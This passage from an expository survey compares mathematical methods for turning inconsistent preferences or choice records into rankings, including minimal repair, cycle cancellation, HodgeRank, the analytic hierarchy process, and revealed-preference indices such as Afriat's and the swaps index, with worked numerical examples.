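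In *Improved Combinatorial Approximation for Feedback Arc Set and Rank Aggregation*, Ostovari and Zarei (2026) reach the same factor of 3 with a faster method, whose expected running time grows only slightly faster than the number of options. In *Tournament Ranking*, Song, Yang and Zang (2026) note that tournaments have a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which can get as close to the optimum as the user likes but takes longer the closer it gets. These results require a comparison for every pair. When some comparisons are missing, the guarantee that Coppersmith and colleagues cite weakens as the number of options grows.

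Greedy heuristics are simpler still. One sorts options by the total weight of their wins. Coppersmith and colleagues show that the total weight of the comparisons this reverses is at most five times the minimum if the two weights for each pair, one in each direction, add up to 1. The running example doesn't meet that condition, but sorting by wins still gives the best order, A (7), B (5), C (3). Sorting by losses, smallest first, gives A (3), C (5), B (7), which reverses comparisons with a total weight of 8.

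### Two exact results from 2026

Liu and colleagues found a large class of cyclic preferences for which the exact weighted answer takes almost no time to compute. In this class, each option has two coordinates (x, y), and the weight of option i over option j equals xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ, so the table of weights has rank two. The weights among any three options can be written this way. In the running example, A = (1, 0), B = (3, 7) and C = (−2, −3) reproduce the strengths 7, 5 and 3.

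Their algorithm, CloseSort, adds one more point, here (−2, −4), so that all the coordinates sum to zero. It then lists the options in counterclockwise order around the origin, starting from the added point. The added point lies at 243 degrees, and A, B and C lie at 0, 67 and 236, so the order is A, B, C. Liu and colleagues prove that this order always gives up the least total weight, whether or not the preferences contain cycles.

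They also prove a formula for the best order's lead over the second-best, which is 2 in the example. The order A, B, C remains the best if the errors in the three reported strengths add up to less than 2. Real comparisons rarely fit the two-coordinate pattern exactly, so the order is usually only an approximation, and the theorem bounds its possible loss.

The other result, from Kawashima and Sukegawa (2026), *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties*, concerns rankings that may contain ties. The analyst gives each pair three weights, for X above Y, Y above X and a tie. Kawashima and Sukegawa draw an arrow toward the loser when one strict ranking has the highest weight, and arrows in both directions when the tie has the highest weight or exactly two weights share the highest value. Their first theorem is that if an arrow leads from X to Y and no path of arrows leads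 back, every optimal ranking puts X strictly above Y.

Their second theorem covers groups of options whose arrows lead from each member to every other. Suppose that, for every pair in such a group, a tie has at least as much weight as either strict ranking. In that case, some optimal ranking ties the whole group, and every optimal ranking ties the pairs for which a tie has more weight than either strict ranking.

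Even when ties are allowed, the ranking closest to a cycle may be a strict one. The standard distance between rankings with ties adds 2 for each strict preference reversed and 1 for each one replaced with a tie. In the running example without strengths, tying all three options gives a distance of 3, while ranking them A, B, C gives only 2. If the analyst counted each tie as less than 2/3, the three-way tie would be closest. The theorems hold for any weights, so they don't determine how much a tie should count.

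### Cancelling cycles instead

In *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm*, Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues (2023) instead treat a cycle of votes as a tie and delete all of it. Each vote for an option in the cycle comes with a vote against it, so they think there is no principled way to conclude from the cycle that one option is better than another.

In the running example, the weakest comparison in the cycle is C over A, with strength 3. Subtracting 3 from each strength leaves A over B with 4, B over C with 2, and C over A with 0. The order is again A, B, C, although the method has deleted 9 of the 15 units of strength.

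The calculation also confirms that no repair could change less total strength than the minimal one. Three separate copies of the cycle fit within the strengths, meaning that no comparison is used more times than its strength. A repair has to break every copy, so the comparisons it changes must have a total strength of at least 3. In some tournaments, called cycle Mengerian, the largest number of cycles that fit this way, counting copies, always equals the smallest total strength a repair can change, whatever the strengths are. Song and colleagues give exact polynomial-time algorithms for these tournaments.

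If the strengths are unknown and each comparison counts as 1, cancelling the cycle deletes all three comparisons and leaves the three options unranked. That avoids an arbitrary choice among three tied orders, but it can discard correct answers. Suppose someone has a consistent ranking of ten options and we record her preference between each option and the next. If she also reports, by mistake, that she prefers the last option to the first, cancelling the cycle deletes nine correct answers along with the wrong one.

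There can be several ways to cancel as much of the cycles as possible. Suppose a person prefers pears to apples, apples to both yogurt and cheese, and both yogurt and cheese to pears. She hasn't compared yogurt with cheese, and each preference has a weight of 1. The preference for pears over apples lies on two cycles, one through yogurt and one through cheese, but its weight is only enough to cancel one of them. Atkinson and colleagues analyse this pattern in votes and cancel half of each cycle. The remaining preferences rank apples first and pears last, with yogurt and cheese in between and unranked against each other.

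They call this solution the strong maximum circulation. Among the solutions that delete as much as possible, it keeps the most comparisons at least partly intact. They prove that the resulting partial order is unique and that a single network-flow calculation finds it in polynomial time. Deleting as *little* as possible in whole cycles is NP-hard and can produce two solutions that contradict each other.

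This method removes as many votes as possible, while Kemeny's removes as few as possible, but the two are mathematically related. Kemeny's rule penalizes every contradicted vote equally. If the penalty instead grows with the distance by which the scores contradict the vote, the problem becomes easy to solve, and its linear-programming dual is to find a maximum circulation.

### Whether the smallest change is the most faithful

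The case for changing as few comparisons as possible is strongest if the cycle comes from random mistakes. Suppose the person has a true linear order and gets each of N comparisons wrong independently with the same probability e. If the true order contradicts r of her answers, the probability of her giving those answers is eʳ(1−e)ᴺ⁻ʳ. With e = 0.1, each additional contradiction makes her answers nine times less likely, so the order that requires changing the fewest answers is the most likely one.

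Even then, the most likely order may not be very likely. If all six orders of three options were equally probable beforehand, a cycle leaves each of the three minimal repairs with a 30% probability. Ailon and Mohri (2007) show in *An efficient reduction of ranking to classification* that if the recorded comparisons differ from the true order on k pairs, the minimal repair differs from it on at most 2k. The running example reaches this limit if her true order is B, C, A. Only her answer "A over B" was then wrong, but the repaired order A, B, C misplaces A relative to both B and C. Ailon and Mohri prove the same bound, on average, for the pivot algorithm, so by this standard the extra work of finding an exact minimum gives no better guarantee.

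When the inconsistency comes from a rule, minimal repair can reverse the most carefully considered answer. Suppose someone compares Tversky's five gambles using the rule he had in mind, choosing the better odds when she notices a difference and the larger prize otherwise. If she notices a difference only between a and e, she chooses the larger prize in nine of the ten pairs and the better odds in the tenth. The unique minimal repair reverses the tenth choice, the only one she based on the odds.

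niplav tests minimal repair with a criterion of local consistency. If someone's preferences among fruits are consistent and only her preferences about food in general are not, a repair should keep her ranking of the fruits. Minimal repair fails this test, and niplav's counterexample is the graph behind the pears and apples above. Giving up pears over apples breaks both cycles at once, while keeping it would mean giving up two other comparisons. So the minimal repair puts apples first and pears last, although the only thing she told us about fruit was that she prefers pears. niplav shows that larger consistent groups can be reversed in the same way. Strengths can prevent it: if she prefers pears with strength 3 and each of her other preferences has strength 1, the cheapest repair keeps pears over apples and gives up one comparison from each cycle.

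niplav proves that if a person prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, every minimal repair keeps the whole group on top. If a repair ranked an outside option above any member of the group, moving the group back to the top would reduce the number of changed comparisons.

Choromanski (2015) argues in *Learning how to rank from heavily perturbed statistics* that minimizing contradictions is the wrong aim when comparisons are reliable only within categories, such as between two cars or two films but not between a car and a film. A global ranking would then let unreliable comparisons between categories affect the order within each one. His algorithm first sorts the options into groups with few internal contradictions and then ranks each group separately. It produces several orderings instead of one, so it can't rank a car against a film.

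The smallest change also depends on what counts as one change. People often state general preferences, such as preferring the train to the plane whatever the destination, and each statement produces many arrows. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, show that removing the fewest arrows can leave a set of arrows that no selection of the original statements would produce. For example, the repaired preferences might rank the train above the plane for Rome but not for Vienna, a distinction the person never made.

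They therefore remove whole statements, and count what is lost in either statements or arrows. In an example with five statements, discarding either of two pairs restores consistency. One pair removes fewer arrows than the other, so counting arrows decides between them where counting statements gives a tie. In other cases the two counts conflict, and keeping more arrows means discarding more statements.

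## Fitting a score to every option by least squares

Minimal repair either keeps a comparison or overrules it entirely, and it produces a ranking without scores. If a person has also said how strongly she prefers one option to another, an analyst can give every option a score and adjust the reported strengths to agree with the scores. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed such a method in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. It is now called HodgeRank, after the branch of geometry it draws on. They designed it for ratings by many people, but it works the same way on one person's comparisons.

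### The objective and its solution

HodgeRank treats each strength of preference as a flow along the edge of a graph between two options. In the running example, the strengths are 7 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 3 for C over A, so a flow of 7 runs from A to B. The record is consistent if the options can be given scores such that each flow equals the score of the option it leaves minus the score of the option it enters.

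Write yᵢⱼ for the strength of i over j, so that yⱼᵢ = −yᵢⱼ, and wᵢⱼ for the weight of the comparison, such as the number of times the person made it. HodgeRank chooses the scores s that minimize

Σ wᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ − yᵢⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all the pairs that she compared. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one linear equation for each option i:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yᵢⱼ.

In words, each option's fitted margins over the others must have the same weighted total as its reported margins. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the fitted margins, so people usually choose scores that sum to zero. Solving the equations for n options takes on the order of n³ steps, whereas minimal repair is NP-hard.

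In the running example, A's margins are 7 and −3, which total 4. B's margins total −2, as do C's. With three options, equal weights, and scores that sum to zero, the left side of each equation is three times the option's score. A therefore scores 4/3, and B and C tie at −2/3.

| Comparison | Reported | Fitted | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| B over C | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C over A | 3 | −2 | 5 |

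Least squares spreads the 15 units of inconsistency evenly around the cycle. This removes the preference for B over C, which minimal repair would keep.

Squaring the errors produces the even spread. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimizing the sum of the absolute errors, which is less sensitive to one extreme answer but requires linear programming. In this example, any way of dividing the 15 units among the three comparisons gives the same total absolute error. Subtracting all 15 from C over A gives the order A, B, C with gaps of 7 and 5, while subtracting 5 from each comparison gives the tie.

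### What the leftover part shows

In the leftover part, as much flows into each option as flows out, so it consists entirely of cycles. It is also at right angles to the fitted part, so the squares of the two parts add up to the total. Here the squares of the reported strengths total 83, of which the scores account for 8 and the leftover part for 75. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the leftover part as a certificate of reliability for the scores. If it is large, they see no reason to think the scores more informative than the cycles. In this example it is 90% of the total, far too large for the scores to pass this test.

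The method can also split the leftover part into local and global cycles. Local cycles show up as curl in triangles of options. A triangle's curl is the sum of the strengths around it, yᵢⱼ + yⱼₖ + yₖᵢ, which is 15 in the running example. Global cycles, also called harmonic flows, run around longer loops while every triangle has a curl of zero. If someone compares four options only in a ring, and prefers each to the next and the last to the first, there are no triangles, so the inconsistency is entirely global. If she compares every pair, there is no global part.

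The distinction affects which parts of a ranking to trust. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer any of the last three foods to any of the first three. Their inconsistencies are local, so the ranking is reliable between the two sets of foods but not within them. Separating the two kinds of cycle can take much more computation than finding the scores, with up to about n⁹ steps when most pairs have been compared.

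Jiang and colleagues tried the method on six films from a Netflix data set, comparing two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. They turned the ratings into strengths by averaging the differences in stars, by averaging the ratios, or by counting only which film each customer rated higher. The film *Witness* came second, first and third respectively. The cyclic share was 0.77 for differences and 0.30 for directions alone. (The paper gives 1.15 for ratios, although a share defined in this way can't exceed 1.)

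They also check single pairs by dividing the average leftover flow in a triangle by the fitted difference between two of its options. If this ratio is above 1, the order of those two options is suspect. The ratio for *Witness* and *October Sky* was 3.6 in one triangle and 4.1 in another, and no other pair had a ratio above 1.

The inconsistent part of the data may contain useful information, which an analyst who keeps only the scores would lose. D'Souza (2020), in *An Application of HodgeRank to Predicting the Outcome of Competitive Events*, extended the method to use the inconsistencies in horse-racing data. Bettors had not fully taken these inconsistencies into account, and betting strategies that used HodgeRank earned abnormal returns.

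### A record without cycles that the scores overturn

Suppose a person prefers A to B by 2, B to C by 10 and A to C by 2. These preferences contain no cycle and fit only the order A, B, C. But the margins total 4 for A, 8 for B and −12 for C. Dividing by the number of options gives least-squares scores of 4/3, 8/3 and −4, which put B first.

When every pair has been compared with equal weight, an option's score is its total margin divided by n. B gets a high score for beating C by a lot, and A gets little for beating both by a little. The fitted difference between two options is therefore a mixture of direct and indirect evidence:

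sᵢ − sⱼ = (2/n)·yᵢⱼ + (1/n)·Σₖ (yᵢₖ + yₖⱼ),

where k runs over the other options. The direct evidence on A and B is 2. The indirect evidence, through C, is 2 − 10 = −8. Two thirds of the first and one third of the second make −4/3. With ten options, the direct comparison would count for only a fifth.

The Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century, works the same way. It gives a candidate one point from each voter for every rival ranked lower. Suppose six voters rank A over B over C and four rank B over C over A. The majority margins are 2 for A over B, 10 for B over C and 2 for A over C. A is the first choice of six voters, but B wins the Borda count by 14 points to 12, with 4 for C. Jiang and colleagues show that HodgeRank always gives the Borda order on complete data, so they regard it as an extension of Borda's rule to records with missing comparisons. They also cite a theorem by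 Saari and Merlin that the Borda count and Kemeny's rule each place the other's top option above the other's bottom option, but their rankings need not agree in any other way.

Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, traces such disagreements to hidden cycles. Subtracting the fitted differences from 2, 10 and 2 leaves a flow of 10/3 from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. The reported preferences contain no cycle because the consistent part outweighs this flow between A and C. The flow is the larger part between A and B, so the reported preferences rank A above B even though the fitted scores rank B above A. If there is no cyclic part, the Borda and Kemeny orders are the same.

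Whether putting B first is a defect depends on what the numbers mean. If they measure real differences in utility, they can't all be right, because A should beat C by 12. When the errors are independent and equally large, the indirect estimate contains two of them and the direct estimate one, so it is sensible to give the indirect estimate half the weight of the direct one, and B may well be better than A. But if the person is sure that she prefers A to B and was guessing at the numbers, her guesses have reversed the only part she was sure of. Requiring A to score at least as high as B doesn't recover her order either, since the best fit under that constraint ties them at 2.

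The overall share of cycles is 31% here, compared with 90% in the running example, so it gives little warning. The check on single pairs gives a clearer warning, since its value is 2.5 for A and B and less than 1 for the other two pairs.

### Comparisons without strengths

niplav applies HodgeRank to preferences without strengths by setting every strength to 1. If the person has compared every pair, each option's score is then its wins minus its losses, divided by n. In a consistent ranking each option has one more win and one fewer loss than the next, so the scores always recover the order. niplav's explanation is that the fit is exact, but this isn't quite right. For the ranking A, B, C the scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, which makes A's lead over C twice its lead over B, although all the strengths were 1.

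If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all equally strongly, HodgeRank gives each option a score of zero. This single ranking is more convenient than the three tied orders that minimal repair returns, but it ranks the options as equal even though she never said she was indifferent between them.

The method also fails niplav's test of local consistency. In the earlier example, she prefers pears to apples, apples to yogurt and cheese, and both of those to pears. Apples score 1/4, yogurt and cheese 0, and pears −1/4, which reverses her one preference between fruits, as minimal repair does. In niplav's tests on small graphs, minimal repair kept consistent groups of preferences intact more often on average than HodgeRank did. niplav conjectures that HodgeRank, like minimal repair, always keeps a group on top if the person prefers all its members to everything else. This held for every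 graph with up to five options and for random samples of graphs with up to 13.

Scores can still be fitted when some comparisons are missing, and they imply how the missing pairs compare. But if she has compared fruits only with fruits and films only with films, the equations don't determine how the two groups relate. The usual solution still gives every option a score, but the apparent ranking of a pear against a film comes only from the convention that fixes the constant.

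When several people supply the ratings, they can gain by exaggerating. In niplav's example, one voter rates a at 4 and b at 3, a second rates b at 4 and c at 3, and a third rates c at 4 and a at 3. All three options then score 0. If the first voter instead reports 5 for a, 3 for b and 1 for c, the scores become 1, 0 and −1, which matches that voter's order. In example code by niplav (2024), the voter only raises a from 4 to 5, and this is enough to put a first with a score of 1/3.

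### Preferences as a vector field

Some options vary continuously, such as combinations of wealth and security. For these, Aird and Shovelain proposed in 2020 to represent preferences as a vector field, where an arrow at each point shows which way the person would like to move. A utility function corresponds to a landscape whose slope matches the arrows everywhere. Inconsistency appears as curl, the tendency of the arrows to rotate. Aird and Shovelain suggest removing it with the Helmholtz decomposition, which separates a field into a slope and a rotation. niplav notes that this approach closely resembles HodgeRank.

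Suppose x and y measure wealth and security relative to what someone has now. She values another unit of wealth at 2 − y and another unit of security at 2 + x. From her present position, she gains a unit of wealth (worth 2) and then a unit of security (worth 3). She then gives up the wealth (a loss of 1) and the security (a loss of 2). She is back where she started, but by her own valuations she is 2 better off. This is the inconsistency that a money pump exploits. Her valuations would be consistent only if the effect of security on the value she places on wealth equaled the effect of wealth on the value she places on security. Here the effects are −1 and +1, so the curl is 2.

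The least-squares repair depends on the region over which the analyst fits it. Over a disc centered on her present position, the best-fitting utility is 2x + 2y, which values wealth and security equally. Over a disc centered at x = 1, y = 1, it is x + 3y, which values security three times as much as wealth, even though her preferences are the same. Holes in the region complicate matters further, because a field can have no curl anywhere and still circulate around a hole, like a global cycle on a graph.

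### The analytic hierarchy process

Decision analysts have long fitted scores to ratios instead of differences. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977, a person says how many times better one option is than another, or chooses a phrase that the method converts to a number, such as 3 for "moderate" dominance and 9 for "extreme". The answers fill a matrix whose entry aᵢⱼ is how many times better option i is than option j, so aⱼᵢ = 1/aᵢⱼ. The answers are consistent if aᵢⱼ·aⱼₖ = aᵢₖ for all i, j and k.

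Saaty's priorities are the principal eigenvector of this matrix, the positive numbers w that satisfy

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ wⱼ = λ wᵢ

for every i, scaled to sum to 1. Each term aᵢⱼwⱼ is an estimate of option i's priority based on its comparison with j, and the equation makes wᵢ proportional to the sum of these estimates. If the answers are consistent, λ equals n, and otherwise it is larger. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1). Dividing it by the average index of random matrices of the same size gives the consistency ratio, and Saaty considered a ratio of up to 0.10 acceptable.

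The main alternative is to multiply the entries in each row and take the nth root. HodgeRank gives this same geometric mean when applied to the logarithms of the ratios. Jiang and colleagues also apply HodgeRank to the logarithms of exchange rates. A curl of zero then means that nobody can profit by trading three currencies in a circle, which was true of the rates they checked among seven currencies.

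With three options, the eigenvector and the geometric mean give the same priorities, and both can reverse a stated preference even when the preferences contain no cycles. If A is twice as good as B, B nine times as good as C, and A twice as good as C, the priorities are about 0.44, 0.46 and 0.11, so B ranks above A. The consistency ratio is around 0.5, so Saaty's test would at least flag the answers for revision.

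A low consistency ratio does not guarantee that the priorities preserve the order of the reported preferences. Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, ask that a stronger reported preference get a larger ratio of priorities whenever some set of priorities can achieve this. In one example, the third option is judged 5 times as good as the fourth, and the first 4 times as good as the third. The eigenvector method gives ratios of 3.39 and 3.83, which reverses their order, although other priorities would preserve the order of all six comparisons. The consistency ratio is 0.05. In another example, no priorities can preserve the order, and the consistency ratio is only 0.03.

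Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reply that this condition covers only direct comparisons, while the eigenvector also reflects chains of comparisons of every length. They reject the geometric mean because, they say, it misses the effects of such chains. But on complete data the geometric mean uses the chains through one other option, as the formula for sᵢ − sⱼ shows. How much weight longer chains should get depends on how errors build up along them, and neither side's argument settles that.

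The best-known objection to the process is rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the others. Saaty and colleagues answer with an example from Corbin and Marley. A woman choosing between two hats leans toward the first, but when the clerk finds a duplicate of it, she takes the second hat to avoid meeting someone in the same one. Suppose the first hat is 3 times as good on looks, the second is 2.5 times as good on comfort, and the two criteria matter equally. The original version of the process scales the priorities under each criterion to sum to 1, which gives the first hat 0.52 and the second 0.48. Adding the duplicate lowers the first hat to 0.33 and the second to 0.35. The scaling alone caused this reversal, since her answers were perfectly consistent.

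Saaty and colleagues consider the reversal legitimate when uniqueness matters. When it doesn't, they recommend the "ideal mode", which divides by the best option's priority instead of the sum. The first hat then leads by 0.70 to 0.67 with or without the duplicate. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, Saaty adds scarcity as another reason new options may rightly change a ranking.

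This reply shows that some reversals are reasonable, but the original version penalizes a duplicated option even if the person doesn't care about uniqueness. If she does care, the analyst can treat "a hat with a twin in the shop" as a different outcome. HodgeRank can also reverse ranks, but only when the strengths are inconsistent. In the case with strengths 2, 10 and 2, removing C puts A back ahead of B.

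### When the scores are cardinal utilities

Differences between least-squares scores are meaningful only if differences between the reported strengths were, even though the scores always look cardinal. If every strength is set to 1, the scores are evenly spaced at 2/3, 0 and −2/3 whether the person barely prefers A to B or would give up a year's salary to get A instead of B. Strengths based on how often she chooses one option over another, as in the Bradley–Terry model, partly measure how consistently she chooses. Dollar amounts have a clear unit, but each extra dollar may matter less to her as the amount grows.

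Even perfectly consistent strengths of preference need a further test before they can serve as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Suppose she prefers A to B by 2, B to C by 10 and A to C by 12. If these are differences in utility, she should be indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability 10/12 and C otherwise. If she would choose the gamble over B only at better odds, the scores may still measure how strongly she feels, but they will wrongly predict her choices under risk.

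The priorities in the analytic hierarchy process require a stronger assumption than a cardinal utility does. Calling one option "three times as good" as another makes sense only if the scale has a natural zero, and a cardinal utility function doesn't have one.

Some preferences about gambles don't fit on such a graph. niplav's example is someone choosing between gambles that yield either α or β, who prefers a 75% chance of α to a 25% chance, but a 30% chance of α to a 70% chance. The first preference implies that α is better than β and the second that β is better than α, so no single strength for the pair can represent both.

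## Finding the ordering closest to a record of choices from menus

Analysts often have no statements of preference, only a record of what someone chose. Each entry lists a menu and the option she took from it. One choice from a menu of five gives more information than one answer about a pair, because she passed over four options instead of one. The record is consistent if some linear order ranks the chosen option first in every menu. If no order does, the analyst can measure how far the record is from consistency and look for the closest order, but both results depend on how distance is defined.

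### Shrinking budgets and discarding choices

Economists first measured this distance for shoppers. A shopper's menu contains every bundle of goods she can afford, so if she buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, economists say that she reveals a preference for the first. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example with two goods, two shopping trips and a budget of 1 on each trip:

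| Trip | Prices of the two goods | Amounts she buys | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.8 |

On each trip she could have bought the other trip's bundle with money to spare, so her choices form a cycle. Four well-known indices measure the inconsistency differently:

- **Afriat's index** (1973) shrinks all budgets by the same proportion until the cycle disappears. Here a cut of 20% is just enough, because it puts the first bundle out of reach on the second trip. The index is therefore 0.8.
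- **Varian's index** (1990) allows a different cut for each choice. Only the second budget has to shrink, so the average cut is 10%.
- **The Houtman–Maks index** (1985) discards whole choices. Discarding either trip restores consistency, which costs half of the record.
- **The money pump index** (2011) adjusts nothing and adds up what a dealer could gain from the cycle. Buying each bundle at the other trip's prices costs 1.3, and the shopper pays 2 for them, so the dealer gains 0.7, or 35% of her spending.

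Afriat's and Varian's methods rank the first bundle above the second because the comparison from the second trip takes a smaller adjustment to remove. Houtman and Maks's method leaves the two orders tied, and the money pump index doesn't produce an order.

Afriat's index is the most common of these, according to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026). It is also quick to compute, while Varian's and Houtman and Maks's are harder. Many studies interpret a score of 0.8 as a shopper wasting 20% of her income. Echenique objects that waste means paying more than necessary for some level of well-being, and that, since no utility function fits her choices, it is unclear what level she could have reached for less. If she only wanted the same two bundles, she could have saved 35%.

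*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends a narrower reading in terms of cost efficiency. On this reading, there is a utility function by which she could never have done better than she did while spending 20% less.

The index can also fail to reflect how often someone is inconsistent. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob share the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches between the two every period. Both score 0.8, although Alice comes much closer to having a single preference. The Houtman–Maks index would distinguish them, because it counts the choices that must be discarded to make the rest consistent, which would be one of Alice's ten and five of Bob's.

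Houtman and Maks's method also works when the menus have no prices. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) adopts it for this reason, in a setting with no single natural point toward which budgets could shrink.

### The swaps index

The Houtman–Maks index discards whole choices, so it treats all mistakes alike. If someone has a clear ranking of ten holidays and once picks the wrong one from the full list, the index is the same whether she picked her second choice or her tenth. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose an index that distinguishes the two cases. For each choice, it counts the options in the menu that a candidate order ranks above the one she chose. They call this count the number of swaps, because her choice would have to swap places with each of those options to become the best in the menu. Picking the second-best holiday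 counts as one swap, and picking the worst counts as nine.

Write f(A, a) for the share of the record in which she faces menu A and chooses a. The swaps index is

I(f) = min over P of Σ f(A, a) · |{x ∈ A : x P a}|,

where P runs over all linear orders and x P a means that P ranks x above a. The order that reaches the minimum is the swaps preference. If every menu is a pair, this is the weighted minimal repair described earlier, and for larger menus the computation is equivalent to the same kind of ordering problem.

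One of their examples has three options and four menus. With convenient numbers, the record is:

- x from {x, y}: 40% of choices
- y from {y, z}: 40%
- y from {x, y, z}: 10%
- z from {x, z}: 10%

The choices from pairs form a cycle. The six possible orders have these costs:

| Order | Choices it contradicts | Swaps, weighted by share |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | y from {x, y, z}; z from {x, z} | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
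| y, z, x | x from {x, y} | 0.4 |
| y, x, z | x from {x, y}; z from {x, z} | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |
| z, x, y | y from {y, z}; y from {x, y, z} | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| x, z, y | y from {y, z}; y from {x, y, z}; z from {x, z} | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| z, y, x | x from {x, y}; y from {y, z}; y from {x, y, z} | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9 |

The swaps preference is x, y, z, at a cost of 0.2.

Apesteguia and Ballester show that seven axioms single out this index, up to the choice of unit. Four require the index to change continuously with the data, equal zero only for consistent records, never fall when two records are mixed, and add up small inconsistencies within the set of records assigned to the same order. Two more require that the names of the options and the ranking of options outside the menu make no difference. The seventh, disjoint composition, requires the index to treat an inconsistent choice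 from a large menu as several inconsistent choices from smaller ones. Their version of the Houtman–Maks index satisfies every axiom except disjoint composition. Afriat's index satisfies only the axioms about zero and mixing.

Disjoint composition is therefore the reason that choosing the worst of ten holidays counts as nine times as bad as choosing the second-best. Whether that is reasonable depends on how mistakes happen. Suppose the chooser goes down her ranking from the top and overlooks each option with a small probability μ. The probability that she takes an option with s better ones above it is then about μˢ, and the order with the fewest swaps is roughly the most likely one. If she instead picks any of the other options with equal probability when she slips, a terrible choice is no stronger evidence against an order than a slightly bad one. If all menus are also the same size and she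 slips equally often in each, the most likely order is the one that contradicts the fewest choices, as in Houtman and Maks's method.

### When the swaps preference is the true one

Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that their method recovers a person's true order if her mistakes satisfy a condition they call monotonicity. For any two options, she must choose the better one at least as often as the worse one across all the menus that contain both, and more often if the record includes a choice between just the two. The true order is then a swaps preference, and it is the only one if the record includes every possible menu.

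The proof starts from any wrong order, which must contain two neighboring options ranked the wrong way round. Swapping them changes the count only where she chose one of them from a menu containing both. In those cases she chose the better option at least as often as the worse one, so the swap can't increase the count. Repeating this step leads to the true order.

Many standard models of mistakes satisfy the condition. One adds independent random errors to the options' utilities, and in another the person misses her best option less than half the time. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) finds that the swaps preference also matches the true preference in its model of fast and slow thinking, if the model satisfies a consistency condition.

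Discarding the fewest choices doesn't always recover the true order under monotonicity. Suppose a person's true order is x, y, z. From {y, z} she chooses y in 10% of the record and z in 20%, and from {x, y, z} she chooses x in 40% and y in 30%. She chose y twice as often as z overall, so the condition holds. The order x, y, z contradicts 50% of her choices, while x, z, y contradicts only 40%, so x, z, y is closer under the Houtman–Maks index. Counting swaps favors the true order, which averages 0.5 swaps per choice. The order x, z, y averages 0.7 because it puts two options above y in the larger menu.

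The condition can fail if she overlooks good options, because she may then rarely choose something she would like best. It also fails for the record with 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, whatever her true order is, because across the menus that contain both options in a pair, she chose x more often than y, y more often than z, and z more often than x. The order x, y, z is the closest to that record, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is her true order.

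The swaps index requires a strict order, so if someone likes two options equally and picks between them at random, it counts half of her choices as mistakes, even though she has done nothing inconsistent. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, point out that the index rates choosing everything with equal probability as the least rational behavior possible. Allowing ties freely would not help, because indifference between all the options fits every record. Apesteguia and Ballester allow ties only when some comparisons are fixed in advance, for example because more of each good is better.

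Ok and Tserenjigmid's alternative counts an option as acceptable if a person chooses it at least λ times as often as the most popular option in the menu. For each λ between 0 and 1, they check whether the acceptable options fit some transitive ranking, which may leave some pairs unranked. Their index of rationality is the share of λ values for which such a ranking exists. The academic with three meeting places chose the favorite in each pair two-thirds of the time. For λ up to ½, both places in every pair are acceptable, and above ½ her choices form a cycle, so she scores ½. A person who picks at random scores 1. Unlike the swaps index, this measure does not select one order as the closest.

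### Children, adults and bundles of goods

Apesteguia and Ballester applied their swaps index to data from an experiment by William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry, published in 2001. The 128 participants were 7, 11 or 21 years old, and each chose a bundle of two goods from 11 different menus. The original study found inconsistent choices among 74% of the 7-year-olds, 38% of the 11-year-olds and 35% of the 21-year-olds. The average swaps index for the three groups was 0.13, 0.07 and 0.08, so the two older groups again differ little.

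Among the 58 participants who made inconsistent choices, the swaps index ranked people almost the same way as the Houtman–Maks index, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Its correlation with Afriat's index was only 0.51. In this experiment, counting swaps instead of discarded choices therefore barely changed how participants ranked by inconsistency, although measuring inconsistency in money changed the ranking considerably.

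The measures could still give different results for individual participants. Participant 119's choices became consistent once two were discarded, but in those two the participant had passed over five bundles that the closest order ranks higher. Participant 60 needed three choices discarded, each with only one better bundle available. Participant 60 is therefore less consistent than participant 119 by the Houtman–Maks index but more consistent by the swaps index. Participant 12 looked fairly consistent by Afriat's measure, with a required budget cut of 12.5%, but needed six swaps.

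These comparisons concern how inconsistent the choices were. They don't test whether the closest orderings match what the participants really wanted, since nobody observed that separately.

### Budgets with infinitely many bundles

Counting better options is impossible when a budget contains infinitely many bundles, so Lu and Netzer (2023), in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*, measure the volume of the better bundles, as Apesteguia and Ballester had suggested. If someone picks bundles at random from a budget, all the preferences Lu and Netzer consider fit her choices equally badly, because under any of them the second of two randomly drawn bundles is better than the first half the time. Random noise of this kind therefore does not affect the comparison between preferences.

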